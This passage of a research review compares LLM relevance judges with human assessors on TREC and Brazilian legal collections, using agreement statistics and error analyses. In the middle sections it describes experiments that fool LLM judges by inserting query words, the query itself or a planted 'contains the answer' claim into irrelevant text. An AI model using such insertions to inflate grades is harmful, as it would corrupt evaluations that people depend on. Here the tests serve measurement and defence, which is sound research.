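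Fernandes and colleagues then had three models grade the same pairs in February 2026: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model for Portuguese. Each model was given two prompts, one asking only for a grade and one asking for a short justification first. With squared weights, kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between two auditors and from 0.32 to 0.53 between an auditor and an LLM, so every auditor agreed at least slightly more with the other auditors than with any LLM. The LLMs agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.63 to 0.91.

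The LLMs graded more generously than the auditors. All six combinations of model and prompt gave fewer 0s than any auditor did, and their average grades were 0.08 to 0.52 of a step above the auditors' mean. Much of this generosity was on results that people did not find hard to grade. Of the 360 pairs that the auditors unanimously called irrelevant, DeepSeek gave a 0 to about three quarters, and GPT-5 mini to only about half. The LLMs may have been more generous partly because they got only the document's text, while the auditors saw a title and summary and could open the full document.

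The LLMs scored much higher on pairs where the auditors were one step apart, matching at least one auditor 73% to 85% of the time. This is an easy test, because a program that always answered 1 would score 100%.

The reference ranking of search systems used the auditors' average grade, rounded to a whole number. Averages exactly halfway between two grades went to the even one, so 0.5 became 0 and 1.5 became 2. The LLMs' rankings of 15 systems matched the reference ranking fairly well on nDCG, with a tau of 0.81 to 0.92, and somewhat less well on precision and recall in the top ten results (0.77 to 0.87).

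Two of the auditors, working alone, reached 0.92 and 0.94 on nDCG, but the other two reached only 0.54. Those two had skipped 87 and 99 of the pairs, and missing grades can distort a ranking even if all the other grades are sound. Their low scores therefore don't show that the LLMs are better judges than they are.

### Readings, thresholds and slips

People can disagree about a result because they interpret the searcher's need differently, draw the line between grades in different places, or make a mistake. In 2012, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* listed much the same causes and said that nobody knew how much each contributed. Later studies give some indication of this but don't calculate the proportion of disagreement due to each cause.

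When raters interpret a query differently, their grades for the same result can differ by any amount. Parry and colleagues asked their researchers to write down what they thought the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted only the link between the two conditions, and rejected nearly everything. In the Brazilian collection, the query "regimento interno" (rules of procedure) could refer to the court's own rules or to those of its training institute. An auditor thinking only of the court might give the institute's rules a 0 while a colleague gives them a 2, even though neither of them sees either document as borderline.

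If two raters have the same need in mind but different thresholds, they disagree only about results that fall between those thresholds, so their disagreements must cluster near a cut point. Parry and colleagues give the example of the query "is cdg airport in main paris". Both researchers wanted the distance or travel time to the city, and they had nearly the same requirements for the top two grades. They disagreed about passages that said only roughly where the airport was, which one accepted as related and the other often did not.

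The Brazilian auditors also seem to have differed over where partial relevance ends and full relevance begins. One gave a grade above 0 to 33% of the documents and another to 38%, so they rejected similar shares. But the first graded three quarters of the accepted documents as fully relevant, and the second only 39%. However, the totals don't show whether the two auditors accepted the same documents.

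Slips can happen anywhere on the scale. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites an analysis by Grossman and Cormack (2011) of disputed labels in a TREC task on legal documents, which attributed most errors to failure to follow the guidelines. However, participants had disputed only the labels they thought were clearly wrong. Some slips probably occur near a cut point because a tired reader can easily miss the one useful sentence in a long document, but there is little direct evidence that slips collect there.

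The duplicates offer the best clue to how the three causes compare, because one person graded both copies, usually with much the same need in mind. In both wt10g and gov2, only 7% of the contradictions were between 0 and 2. Among the pairs that divided the Brazilian auditors, 40% had both a 0 and a 2. Part of this difference arises because four people's grades are more likely than two labels to include both extremes. But the difference is also consistent with shifting thresholds causing many of the one-step disagreements near a cut point, and different readings of the need causing many of the wide ones.

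To measure how much a written description of the searcher's need improves agreement, several people would have to grade the same results with and without one. Parry and colleagues came close when they gave their researchers fixed descriptions for three queries. Agreement was much higher on the query of medium difficulty than on the hardest one, but they didn't test the same query with and without a description, so the experiment can't show how much the descriptions helped.

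## How well do LLM judges agree with people, grade by grade?

For the LLMJudge challenge, Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of LLM labels with the grades of TREC's assessors. The judge with the highest kappa gave 53% of the passages the same grade as the assessors, compared with the 35% expected by chance. Most of its mismatches were off by only one grade, and fewer than half of them changed whether a passage counted as relevant at the usual cutoff, between grades 1 and 2.

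### Early results, 2023 and 2024

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) notes that in one year of TREC, assessors needed more than 700 hours to grade some 86,000 documents, at a cost of about $15,000. An LLM could help by summarizing documents for an assessor or proposing grades for the assessor to accept or reject, or it could grade alone. In a pilot experiment, GPT-3.5 and the chatbot YouChat graded alone, using simple prompts. Their agreement with people on yes-or-no labels was low and uneven. Thomas and colleagues report kappas of 0.26 to 0.40 for the pilot, while Arabzadeh and Clarke report 0.07 to 0.49.

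Thomas and colleagues then got much better results from GPT-4 with longer prompts. They sampled 3,000 documents from a 2004 TREC collection called Robust, 1,000 for each of its three grades, and tried 32 versions of a prompt. When grades 1 and 2 both counted as relevant, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across these versions. Rewording the best prompt produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, so the figure reported for an LLM judge can depend heavily on how its prompt is worded.

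The kappa of 0.64 also depends on the mix of documents in the sample. Two thirds of the sampled documents were relevant, compared with less than 6% of all the documents that TREC's assessors had graded. GPT-4 labelled about 79% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others as relevant. At those rates, kappa over the full set would be about 0.40. The assessors agreed with 94% of GPT-4's "relevant" labels in the sample, but would agree with only about a third in the full set.

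Upadhyay and colleagues applied the method to the Deep Learning track with UMBRELA, which runs on GPT-4o. Across the track's five years, kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 on four grades and from 0.42 to 0.50 on yes-or-no labels, with the lowest value on both scales in 2023.

Farzi and Dietz gave UMBRELA's prompt to four other models, which graded only the 25 queries in the LLMJudge test set. They copied GPT-4o's results from the original study, which used all 82 queries from 2023. For a fairer comparison, the table below takes GPT-4o's 2023 figures from a team that ran UMBRELA on the same 25 queries. Each cell gives kappa on four grades, then on yes-or-no labels.

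| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.23 / 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.11 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.32 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.05 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.21 |

DeepSeek V3 is about as good as GPT-4o. The small models do worst on the four-grade scale. FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, hardly beats chance on that scale. On yes-or-no labels, though, it does better than the ten times larger Llama 3 8B in two of the three years. Apparently it can tell answers from non-answers to some degree but can't use the finer grades. Each kappa pools all the grades, so the table doesn't show which grades the models got wrong, although Farzi and Dietz call these figures "per-label agreement".

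### The models of 2026

Agreement has risen only a little since then. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached four-grade kappas of 0.41 for 2019 and 0.39 for 2020, according to *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026). These are 0.04 to 0.05 higher than GPT-4o's.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest general-purpose models with results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. In the main test, Sonnet received up to 100 passages per request, the official grade definitions, the usual share of each grade and a few labeled examples from other queries. Its agreement with the assessors, measured by ordinal alpha, was 0.50 to 0.64 on the five years of the Deep Learning track, 0.48 on Robust and 0.68 on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical articles. Ordinal alpha gives credit for near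 misses, so these values can't be compared with the kappas above.

Sonnet, grading one passage at a time with UMBRELA's prompt, was two or more grades off on at most 7.7% of the 2022 passages it graded. This doesn't show that it read the passages closely. For each query, Agichtein and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 write short programs that grade passages mostly by looking for particular words and phrases. On the 2019 to 2021 labels, these programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Sonnet did.

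In October 2026, Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested a different kind of model. Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, reads ordinary text but doesn't write any. It chooses from a fixed set of answers, which is all that grading requires, and costs far less to run than a large LLM. Fernandes and Pereira used four collections, but LLMs had produced the original labels for two of them, so only the other two measure agreement with people:

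- NormasTCU, the collection of court rules and other legal acts that four auditors graded.
- Ulysses-RFCorpus, which contains bills from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. It has 692 queries, and one expert graded each of its 8,205 query–document pairs.

NormasTCU and Ulysses-RFCorpus both use grades from 0 to 2. Jev's kappa, with squared weights, was 0.52 on NormasTCU and 0.65 on Ulysses-RFCorpus. Three LLMs had earlier reached 0.32 to 0.53 on NormasTCU, but their grades were compared with those of individual auditors. Jev's kappa was measured against the auditors' combined grade, which is less noisy and therefore easier to match.

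Researchers have tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek V3, gpt-oss-120b and the two Claude 5.5 models against English TREC labels, and Fernandes and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 against the Brazilian ones. None of these studies tested the most powerful models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the end of 2026. Apart from Jev's, the most detailed results by grade come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

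### Forty-two judges on the same passages

The LLMJudge challenge is useful because every judge graded the same 4,423 query–passage pairs from TREC 2023. Eight teams submitted 42 sets of labels, nine of which were baselines from the organizers. The table shows eight of the 42 sets. The three middle columns give kappa after splitting the scale at 0|1, 1|2 and 2|3.

| Judge | Four grades | 1, 2 and 3 relevant | 2 and 3 relevant | Only 3 relevant | Kendall's tau |
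|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt | 0.286 | 0.416 | 0.399 | 0.315 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on TREC labels from 2019 to 2022 | 0.282 | 0.409 | 0.390 | 0.308 | 0.918 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 0.277 | 0.417 | 0.428 | 0.305 | 0.909 |
| Llama 3, nine prompts combined by a classifier | 0.206 | 0.401 | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.909 |
| Llama 3 8B with a version of Bing's prompt | 0.188 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0.944 |
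| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on TREC labels from 2019 to 2021 | 0.176 | 0.310 | 0.238 | 0.028 | 0.952 |
| FLAN-T5-large, checking for answers to ten questions | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.288 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

UMBRELA on GPT-4o had the highest four-grade kappa of the 42 judges, at 0.286. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters scored almost as high. A different GPT-4o judge, which used a plain prompt, had the highest Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.50.

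The judges in the lower rows fail in different ways. The Llama 3 judge with Bing's prompt never gave a 3, so its kappa at 2|3 is zero, though it did reasonably well at the other two cuts. GPT-3.5 gave a 0 to only 777 passages, while the assessors gave a 0 to 2,005, so its kappa at 0|1 is very low. But it gave a 1 to many of the passages it should have graded 0, which kept them on the correct side of 1|2. The FLAN-T5 judge never gave a 2 and is the only one of the 42 judges whose lowest kappa is at 1|2.

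The top judge's team said it struggled to get above 0.3 on the development set, although values of 0.4 to 0.6 appear in the literature. At least part of this gap comes from comparing different scales. The published figures at that level for UMBRELA and GPT-4 were for yes-or-no labels, and the team's own judge also reached about 0.4 on such labels.

The development set seems to have misled some teams. It had proportionally fewer 2s and 3s than the test set, so grading strictly worked better there. One team combined two versions of UMBRELA by always taking the lower grade, which beat either version alone on the development data. On the test set, the combination scored 0.274, below plain UMBRELA's 0.286. Another team fine-tuned a second Llama model with the development labels added to the training data. This model gave a 0 to 2,920 test passages, while the first gave a 0 to 2,353, and its kappa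 was lower, at 0.259 compared with 0.282. A judge's kappa therefore depends partly on whether it happens to be as strict as the people who labeled the test set.

Judges with low kappas often still ranked search systems accurately. Across the 42 judges, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, while Kendall's tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The highest tau, 0.952, belonged to a fine-tuned Llama model with a kappa of only 0.176. GPT-3.5 with the simple prompt had one of the lowest kappas but ranked the systems slightly more accurately than the judge with the highest kappa. Jev's taus were also high, at 0.90 to 0.93 on the two Brazilian collections.

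### Which grades do LLMs match least often?

Upadhyay and colleagues report roughly how often UMBRELA matched each human grade over the five years of the Deep Learning track. Combining those rates with the number of passages at each grade gives an estimate of how the disagreements are spread across the grades.

| Human grade | Share of passages | UMBRELA gave the same grade | Estimated share of all disagreements |
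|---|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 57% | about 75% | 36% |
| 1, related | 22% | about 50% | 29% |
| 2, highly relevant | 14% | about 30% | 25% |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 7% | about 45% | 10% |

UMBRELA did worst on grade 2, which is for passages whose answer is unclear or buried in other material. Passages that people graded 1 or 2 make up 36% of the total but about 54% of the disagreements. This seems to strongly support the idea that partial answers cause the disagreements.

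UMBRELA's estimated error rate was 58% on the middle grades and 28% on the end grades. This is weaker evidence than it looks that middle grades are harder to judge, because random one-grade errors would produce about the same two-to-one ratio. A judge can miss a middle grade in either direction but an end grade in only one.

The top of the scale is harder for LLM judges than the bottom. UMBRELA missed more than half of the passages that assessors had graded 3, a higher error rate than for passages graded 1. In the 2019 data, Upadhyay and colleagues found many passages that people graded 3 and the LLM graded 0, the largest disagreement the scale allows. The two judges are very unlikely to have seen those passages as borderline between the same two grades.

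Jev's results are similar. It matched 49% of the experts' 1s (partially relevant) in both Brazilian collections, its lowest rate in each. For 0s (irrelevant), the rate was only slightly higher in NormasTCU, at 55%, but it was 74% in Ulysses-RFCorpus. For 2s, it was about 60% in both.

LLM judges have a reputation for grading generously, and the 2019 to 2021 labels support it. Arabzadeh and Clarke count 14,961 non-relevant labels (grade 0) from UMBRELA for those years, against 17,376 from people. (The human figure is probably a slip for 17,276, the sum of the yearly counts.) UMBRELA also gave 3,063 passages the top grade of 3, 26% more than the 2,429 that people did. If UMBRELA graded every passage, additional 1s and 2s account for most of the difference in 0s, and additional 3s for less than a third. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models, which often raised non-relevant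 passages to a middle grade but rarely to the top.

On the LLMJudge passages from 2023, however, the same prompt and model were stricter than the assessors. UMBRELA gave 2,335 passages a 0 and 249 a 3, while the assessors gave 2,005 a 0 and 377 a 3. Jev was likewise too generous on NormasTCU, where it overrated 283 documents and underrated 84, but somewhat too strict on Ulysses-RFCorpus, where it overrated 1,265 and underrated 1,618. GPT-4 was also stricter than TREC's assessors on the Robust sample, where it judged 44% of the documents not relevant and the assessors judged 33% not relevant.

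Of the 42 LLMJudge judges, 28 put more passages above the 1|2 cut than the assessors did and 14 put fewer. So LLM judges are often more generous than human raters, but this depends on the model, the prompt and how strict the raters were.

### How many disagreements are near misses, and which cut do they cross?

For the top LLMJudge judge, UMBRELA on GPT-4o, the published kappas and label counts are enough to work out how many passages fell on opposite sides of each cut. The assessors put 1,185 passages above 1|2 and the LLM put 857 there, which means an expected chance agreement of 64.2%. A kappa of 0.3985 then requires an actual agreement of 78.5%:

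p_o = 0.642 + 0.3985 × (1 − 0.642) = 0.785

The LLM and the assessors disagreed on the remaining 952 passages (21.5%). Because the LLM accepted 328 fewer passages overall than the assessors did, it must have rejected 640 that they accepted and accepted 312 that they rejected.

The same calculation gives 1,298 passages at the 0|1 cut and 400 at 2|3. Across the whole scale, the LLM and the assessors disagreed on 2,062 passages, and between 71% and 86% of these disagreements were one grade apart. This range follows from the number of cuts crossed. A disagreement crosses one cut for each grade of distance, so one between 0 and 3 crosses three. The crossings total 2,650, which is 588 more than one per disagreement. Each disagreement wider than one grade adds one or two extra crossings, so between 294 and 588 disagreements were that wide.

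Fernandes and Pereira published the full tables of counts for Jev, so no such calculation is needed. The percentages in the lower rows are shares of all disagreements, and they overlap because a disagreement of two or more grades crosses more than one cut.

| | GPT-4o, LLMJudge | Jev, NormasTCU | Jev, Ulysses-RFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs graded | 4,423 | 812 | 8,205 |
| Disagreements | 2,062 | 367 | 2,883 |
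| One grade apart | 71–86% | 88% | 85% |
| One grade apart if grades were independent | 59% | 67% | 57% |
| Cross the cut between 0 and 1 | 63% | 72% | 63% |
| Cross the cut between 1 and 2 | 46% | 40% | 52% |
| Cross the cut between 2 and 3 | 19% | no grade 3 | no grade 3 |

Most disagreements are by only one grade, but this is partly because the grading scales are short. If two judges graded independently, each with their usual mix of grades, more than half of their disagreements would be by one grade. The observed shares exceed chance by 12 to 27 percentage points for GPT-4o, and for Jev by 21 points on NormasTCU and 28 on Ulysses-RFCorpus, so the judges' errors do concentrate on neighboring grades.

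In more than half of GPT-4o's disagreements with human raters (1,110 of 2,062), both grades are on the same side of the line between 1 and 2. In at least 710 of those, one judge gave a 0 and the other a 1, so both thought the passage didn't answer the query and differed only on whether it was on topic.

The 0|1 boundary is the hardest by number of crossings in all three columns. Kappa is usually lowest at 2|3, as it is for 40 of the 42 LLMJudge judges. It is lowest at 1|2 for one judge and highest there for 20. For Jev, kappa is 0.39 at 0|1 and 0.44 at 1|2 on NormasTCU, and 0.56 at both on Ulysses-RFCorpus. The 1|2 boundary is therefore not the hardest overall by either measure.

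Grade 3 is rare, which lowers kappa, so the low kappas at 2|3 exaggerate how hard that boundary is. At 1|2, GPT-4o accepted 46% of the passages that the assessors accepted and 10% of those they rejected. The same rates would give a kappa of 0.30 at 2|3, where the actual kappa was 0.31, and 0.35 at 0|1, where it was 0.42. By this rough correction, GPT-4o was about as good at recognizing perfect answers as at recognizing answers, and somewhat better at recognizing passages on the right subject.

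A one-grade disagreement does not necessarily mean that the passage was borderline. The judge may have misgraded an easy passage by one grade, or the assessor may have, since assessors often contradict themselves when they see the same text again. A small difference in strictness is unlikely to explain all the disagreements, because 14% to 29% of GPT-4o's and 12% to 15% of Jev's were at least two grades wide. Many of these probably come from a different reading of the query or an outright mistake.

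Arabzadeh and Clarke measured how often an LLM method put two passages for the same query in the same order as the human grades did. This test doesn't depend on where a judge sets the boundaries between grades. For each query, they called the passages with the highest human grade "best", those with a 0 "unacceptable" and everything in between "acceptable". They used GPT-4o, with data from the Deep Learning labels from 2019 to 2021 and ANTIQUE, a collection of questions from Yahoo Answers.

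The pairwise judge, which sees two passages and picks the better one, agreed with the human order on 91% of the pairs that matched a best passage with an unacceptable one. Agreement fell to 71% when the best passage was paired with an acceptable one. So passages of similar quality are harder to tell apart even for a judge that assigns no grades, which is better evidence that close cases are hard than the one-grade disagreements are. But the test can't isolate the boundary between grades 1 and 2, because both count as "acceptable" for any query that has a 3.

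The other methods did less well, partly because they produce ties. UMBRELA ranked the best passage above the unacceptable one in 79% of pairs. A method that counts how many key facts a passage supports did so in 77%, but results for such methods varied a lot between datasets. When the pair was closer, with a best passage and an acceptable one, the binary judge gave both the same label 77% of the time.

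## Why do LLM judges misgrade partly satisfactory results?

In the LLMJudge test, GPT-4o rejected many passages that TREC's assessors had accepted and accepted many that they had rejected. Neither generosity nor strictness alone would explain errors in both directions. Researchers have tested several more specific explanations, often by changing one thing about a passage or the passages around it and checking whether the grade changes.

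### Irrelevant passages with a middle grade

Yu and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for generous grading. Each model used variations of UMBRELA's prompt to grade passages that assessors had labelled for the Deep Learning track in 2019 and 2020. The table compares the models' grades with the assessors', with the 2019 figure first in each cell and the 2020 figure second.

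| Model | Overrated | Underrated | Kappa on four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% / 67% | 8% / 5% | 0.11 / 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% / 55% | 10% / 7% | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% / 51% | 12% / 8% | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47% / 45% | 10% / 7% | 0.22 / 0.24 |

Much of the gap between overrating and underrating could come from plain inaccuracy. A passage with a human grade of 0 can't be underrated, and with the track's usual mix of grades, a judge that picked grades at random would overrate 57% of the passages and underrate 18%. Three of the four models overrated slightly less often than that. They also underrated less often than a random judge would, which suggests some real generosity, but a model with a kappa of 0.1 or 0.2 can overrate more often than it underrates even without a generous standard.

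Other studies suggest that LLM judges share a more lenient standard than people. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) had five LLMs judge passages from 2020 and found that they accepted substantially more passages than people did, regardless of which search system returned them. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) studied a related task, deciding which facts about a user are relevant. People marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while LLMs marked 40% to 60%. The average kappa was 0.43 between people, 0.60 between LLMs, and 0.30 between a person and an LLM. The LLMs would not agree with each other so well if their extra "relevant" labels were random errors.

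In most of the overratings in Yu and colleagues' data, the models gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2. If 0 and 1 are counted as irrelevant and 2 and 3 as relevant, only the 2s are still overratings. The models overrated more passages when they had to answer yes or no than when they graded from 0 to 3 and Yu and colleagues split the grades this way. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no judge has no intermediate grade for a passage that is on the subject but contains no answer.

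### Ties between unequal passages

Yu and colleagues also ran a pairwise test on passages with different human grades. They counted a choice as a tie if it changed with the order of the passages, as Arabzadeh and Clarke did in their version.

The models' choices resulted in ties on 24% to 45% of pairs, and the models picked the worse passage both times on only 4% to 10%. When a model picked the same passage both times, it chose the better one 85% to 93% of the time. Ties became more common as the two passages got closer in quality, but they also occurred in nearly a third of the comparisons that paired one of a query's best passages with a non-relevant one.

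Yu and colleagues count ties as overrating because the model treats a worse passage as equal to a better one, but it could just as well be underrating the better passage. A model that always picked the first passage, regardless of the text, would tie on every pair without overrating either passage. The ties show that these models often can't tell two passages apart, even when the difference is large.

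The models seemed about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct grades. An LLM assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and Yu and colleagues used the probability of the chosen answer as a measure of confidence. For passages that Gemma called relevant in the 2019 data, average confidence was 0.987 when the assessors agreed and 0.989 when they didn't. On about three quarters of the tied pairs, the models gave contradictory answers in the two orders, each with more than 95% confidence. If the mistakes came from uncertainty between two neighboring grades, the probability should have been split between those grades. These probabilities may be a poor measure of uncertainty, in which case they are also a poor way to choose passages for a person to check.

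### Length, meaning and matching words

To find out what affected the models' grades, Yu and colleagues had another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite passages in the active and passive voice, summarize them, expand them, and check that each version kept the original meaning. Active and passive versions got nearly the same grades, but summaries consistently got lower grades than the originals.

By the official definitions, a good summary should score at least as high as the original, because it removes the clutter that separates a 2 from a 3. The models therefore seem to mark short passages down. Some summaries may instead have left out the one detail that answered the query, and Gemini may have missed this when it checked its own work.

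Expansion raised the grades of many passages that had started low and lowered some that had started high, but length may not be the reason. Yu and colleagues had chosen the passages by the grade each model first gave them. Since a grade of 0 can only rise and a grade of 3 can only fall, any rewrite that made the model's grades vary at random would produce some of this pattern.

The insertion experiment is easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the model had called non-relevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these three:

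| Added sentence | Grade it deserves | What the models gave |
|---|---|---|
| An answer without the query's words, which says that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger all their lives | 2, since there is now an answer among unrelated material | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| A statement that the words "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | No higher than before | Gemma graded it about as high as the real answer, while Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
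| The query itself | No higher than before, since a question is not an answer | Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were more resistant |

The middle column applies the track's definitions, which reserve a 3 for passages that deal only with the question. A passage with one useful sentence followed by unrelated text is clearly a 2, so only the 1s in the first row are errors. Yu and colleagues read that row differently, taking the shortage of 3s as a sign that the models fail to recognize an answer that uses different words. The other two rows are much more worrying, because Gemma gave a higher grade to a repeated question than the models usually gave to an actual answer.

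The small models' rates of overrating don't carry over to larger models. On the same two years of labels, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors far better than any of the small models did, and it graded the 2023 passages more strictly than the assessors did. But at least one newer model also tends to move irrelevant results into the middle of the scale. Fernandes and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini gave the middle grade to 41% or 42% of the 812 query-document pairs from the Brazilian court collection, depending on the prompt, while the four auditors gave it to between 8% and 23%.

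Small models are most useful for showing that a particular edit to a passage *can* change its grade, since everything else stays the same. The insertions also avoid a problem with most tests on these labels, which is that models may have seen the passages and their official grades in training. Models can't have memorized a passage that Yu and colleagues had only just altered.

### Query words in the wrong passages

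Query words affect larger models too. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine LLMs grade 4,222 passages from the track's 2021 and 2022 labels, using three different prompts. The assessors agreed with 82% to 98% of the five best models' "not relevant" labels, but with only 39% to 69% of their "relevant" labels. The researchers conclude that LLMs lean toward calling passages relevant.

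Most of the models accepted more passages than the human assessors did. The assessors accepted 33%, while Cohere's Command-R+ accepted 70% to 84%. But GPT-4o with the simplest prompt accepted 32%. It wrongly accepted about 10% of all passages and wrongly rejected about 11%, so it had little overall lean toward either label. Its "relevant" labels were still less reliable than its "not relevant" ones (69% correct against 84%), because there were fewer of them and a similar number of errors made up a larger share.

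Alaofi and colleagues read the disputed passages and noticed that wrongly accepted ones often contained the query's words without helping the reader. On average, the passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words, compared with 74% for those it rightly accepted and 71% for those it rejected. Matching words may mislead the model, or passages with many of them may be closer to the subject and so harder for anyone to grade.

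Alaofi and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the two possibilities. They made nonsense passages by drawing 100 words at random from a collection of American English, and also took real passages that both the assessors and the LLM had rejected. They then inserted either the full query or its separate words at random positions in each passage. This made none of the passages more useful, so the right grade was still 0.

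With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the full query. The real passages misled the models more than the nonsense did, but GPT-4 mostly raised them only to a 1. This error is less serious than it sounds because a search system had returned these passages for the query, so some were probably close to "related" already, and a 1 counts as relevant only if the cutoff is between 0 and 1.

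Matching words misled GPT-4o much less than GPT-4, especially in nonsense text. Most of the large models ignored a planted statement that the passage contained the exact answer, so they did not simply accept any claim in the text. Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which matching words also affected human raters.

One later result seems to contradict theirs. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) took non-relevant Wikipedia articles and compared the probability of relevance that Llama 3.1 8B gave each one with its BM25 score, a standard measure of how well a document's words match a query. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for one set of queries and 0.28 for another, and they conclude that matching words do not explain much of the model's false acceptances.

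But all of these articles came from the top 100 results of a merged ranking of search systems, so nearly all probably matched the query's words well. If word matching varied that little, it couldn't correlate strongly with grading mistakes. The insertion experiments are better evidence that query words raise grades. The weak correlation suggests that query words account for only some of the mistakes, at least among documents that already match the query fairly well.

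### Do LLMs find the part that people found useful?

A long document with one useful paragraph is a common kind of partly satisfactory result. An LLM may accept such a document because it found the paragraph or because something else looked relevant, and the label would be the same either way. Saha and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they used collections from 2009 and 2010 in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant part of each article. The queries came with a full written description of what the searcher needed.

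The models received articles that contained relevant text, along with six worked examples, and were asked to copy out the relevant parts. With one set of examples, Llama 3.1 8B found 71% of the text that people had highlighted in the 2009 articles, and 52% of the text it picked out was text they had highlighted. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 81% and 58%.

Llama got its 71% partly by marking so much text, more than half of the article in 81% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini was more selective, but how much it marked depended on the examples. In one setting it marked more text than people did in 72% of the articles, and in another it marked less than they did in about half.

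Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered over several places. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of its selected text that people had also highlighted fell from 62% for articles with a single relevant part to 50% for the others. The share was also lower for long articles with only a small relevant part. Some of that drop would occur even if a judge highlighted at random, because random highlights are right more often in an article that is mostly relevant. There is little information on how closely two people's highlights would match, so it is unclear how far 58% is from a good human score.

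An LLM that marks most of an article when people marked only one paragraph has not found what makes the article useful. If it then labels the article relevant, it agrees with the human raters for a partly wrong reason. It might well give the same label to a similar article that lacks the useful paragraph.

### Queries read too narrowly

So far the errors have mostly been about accepting too much. Mohtadi and Demartini found many cases of the opposite by looking for kinds of passages on which LLMs and assessors repeatedly disagree. They used the 2019 and 2020 labels and four judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1. Their method has four steps:

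1. A language model called INSTRUCTOR converts each query and passage together into one list of numbers, so that pairs with similar meaning end up close to each other.
2. A clustering program groups the pairs wherever they lie densely. It leaves isolated pairs out and labels them "noise".
3. Within each group, Mohtadi and Demartini compute the agreement between an LLM and the assessors for each query, using AC1 and the 1|2 cut.
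4. For each query, they subtract the lowest agreement from the highest. A large difference means that the LLM agreed with the assessors on some kinds of passages for that query and not on others.

They then read the ten worst queries from each year, many of which asked for a definition or description, such as "physical description of spruce" or "definition of admirable". The LLMs tended to favor passages that resembled dictionary entries and rejected passages that explained the thing by describing or applying it, which the assessors had accepted. For "wedding dress alteration cost", assessors accepted passages that discussed the cost in context, while LLMs often either accepted only passages with specific figures or accepted unrelated financial material.

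For the query "medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation", the assessors accepted passages about Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP machines, which push air through a mask, but the LLMs rejected them. The query is about how Medicare, the US health insurance program, uses the term, though a doctor who takes mechanical ventilation to mean a tube in the windpipe might agree with the LLMs.

Some errors were misreadings. LLMs took "nonconformity in earth science", a geological term for a type of boundary between rock layers, to be about social nonconformity. Such errors have little to do with partial answers, since a model that mistakes the subject can misgrade even a perfect passage.

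*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough check from a separate experiment, in which GPT-4o graded passages that assessors had graded 2, for ten queries from 2019. For "what is the daily life of thai people", which is also on Mohtadi and Demartini's list, GPT-4o's average grade was between 0.5 and 1.2, depending on the other passages in the request. Its average was 0.2 to 1.0 for "lps laws definition" and 1.9 to 2.6 for a plain factual question about whether a bacterium causes pneumonia. But the average for "exons definition biology", another query on the list, was 1.6 to 2.4, so asking for a definition doesn't always make GPT-4o too strict.

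Mohtadi and Demartini's list also has a statistical weakness. A group of three or four passages can easily have very high or very low agreement by luck, so the difference between the highest and lowest agreement tends to be larger for queries whose passages are spread over many small groups. Some queries may be on the list for this reason. The examples are still useful for describing what goes wrong, but they don't show how often it happens.

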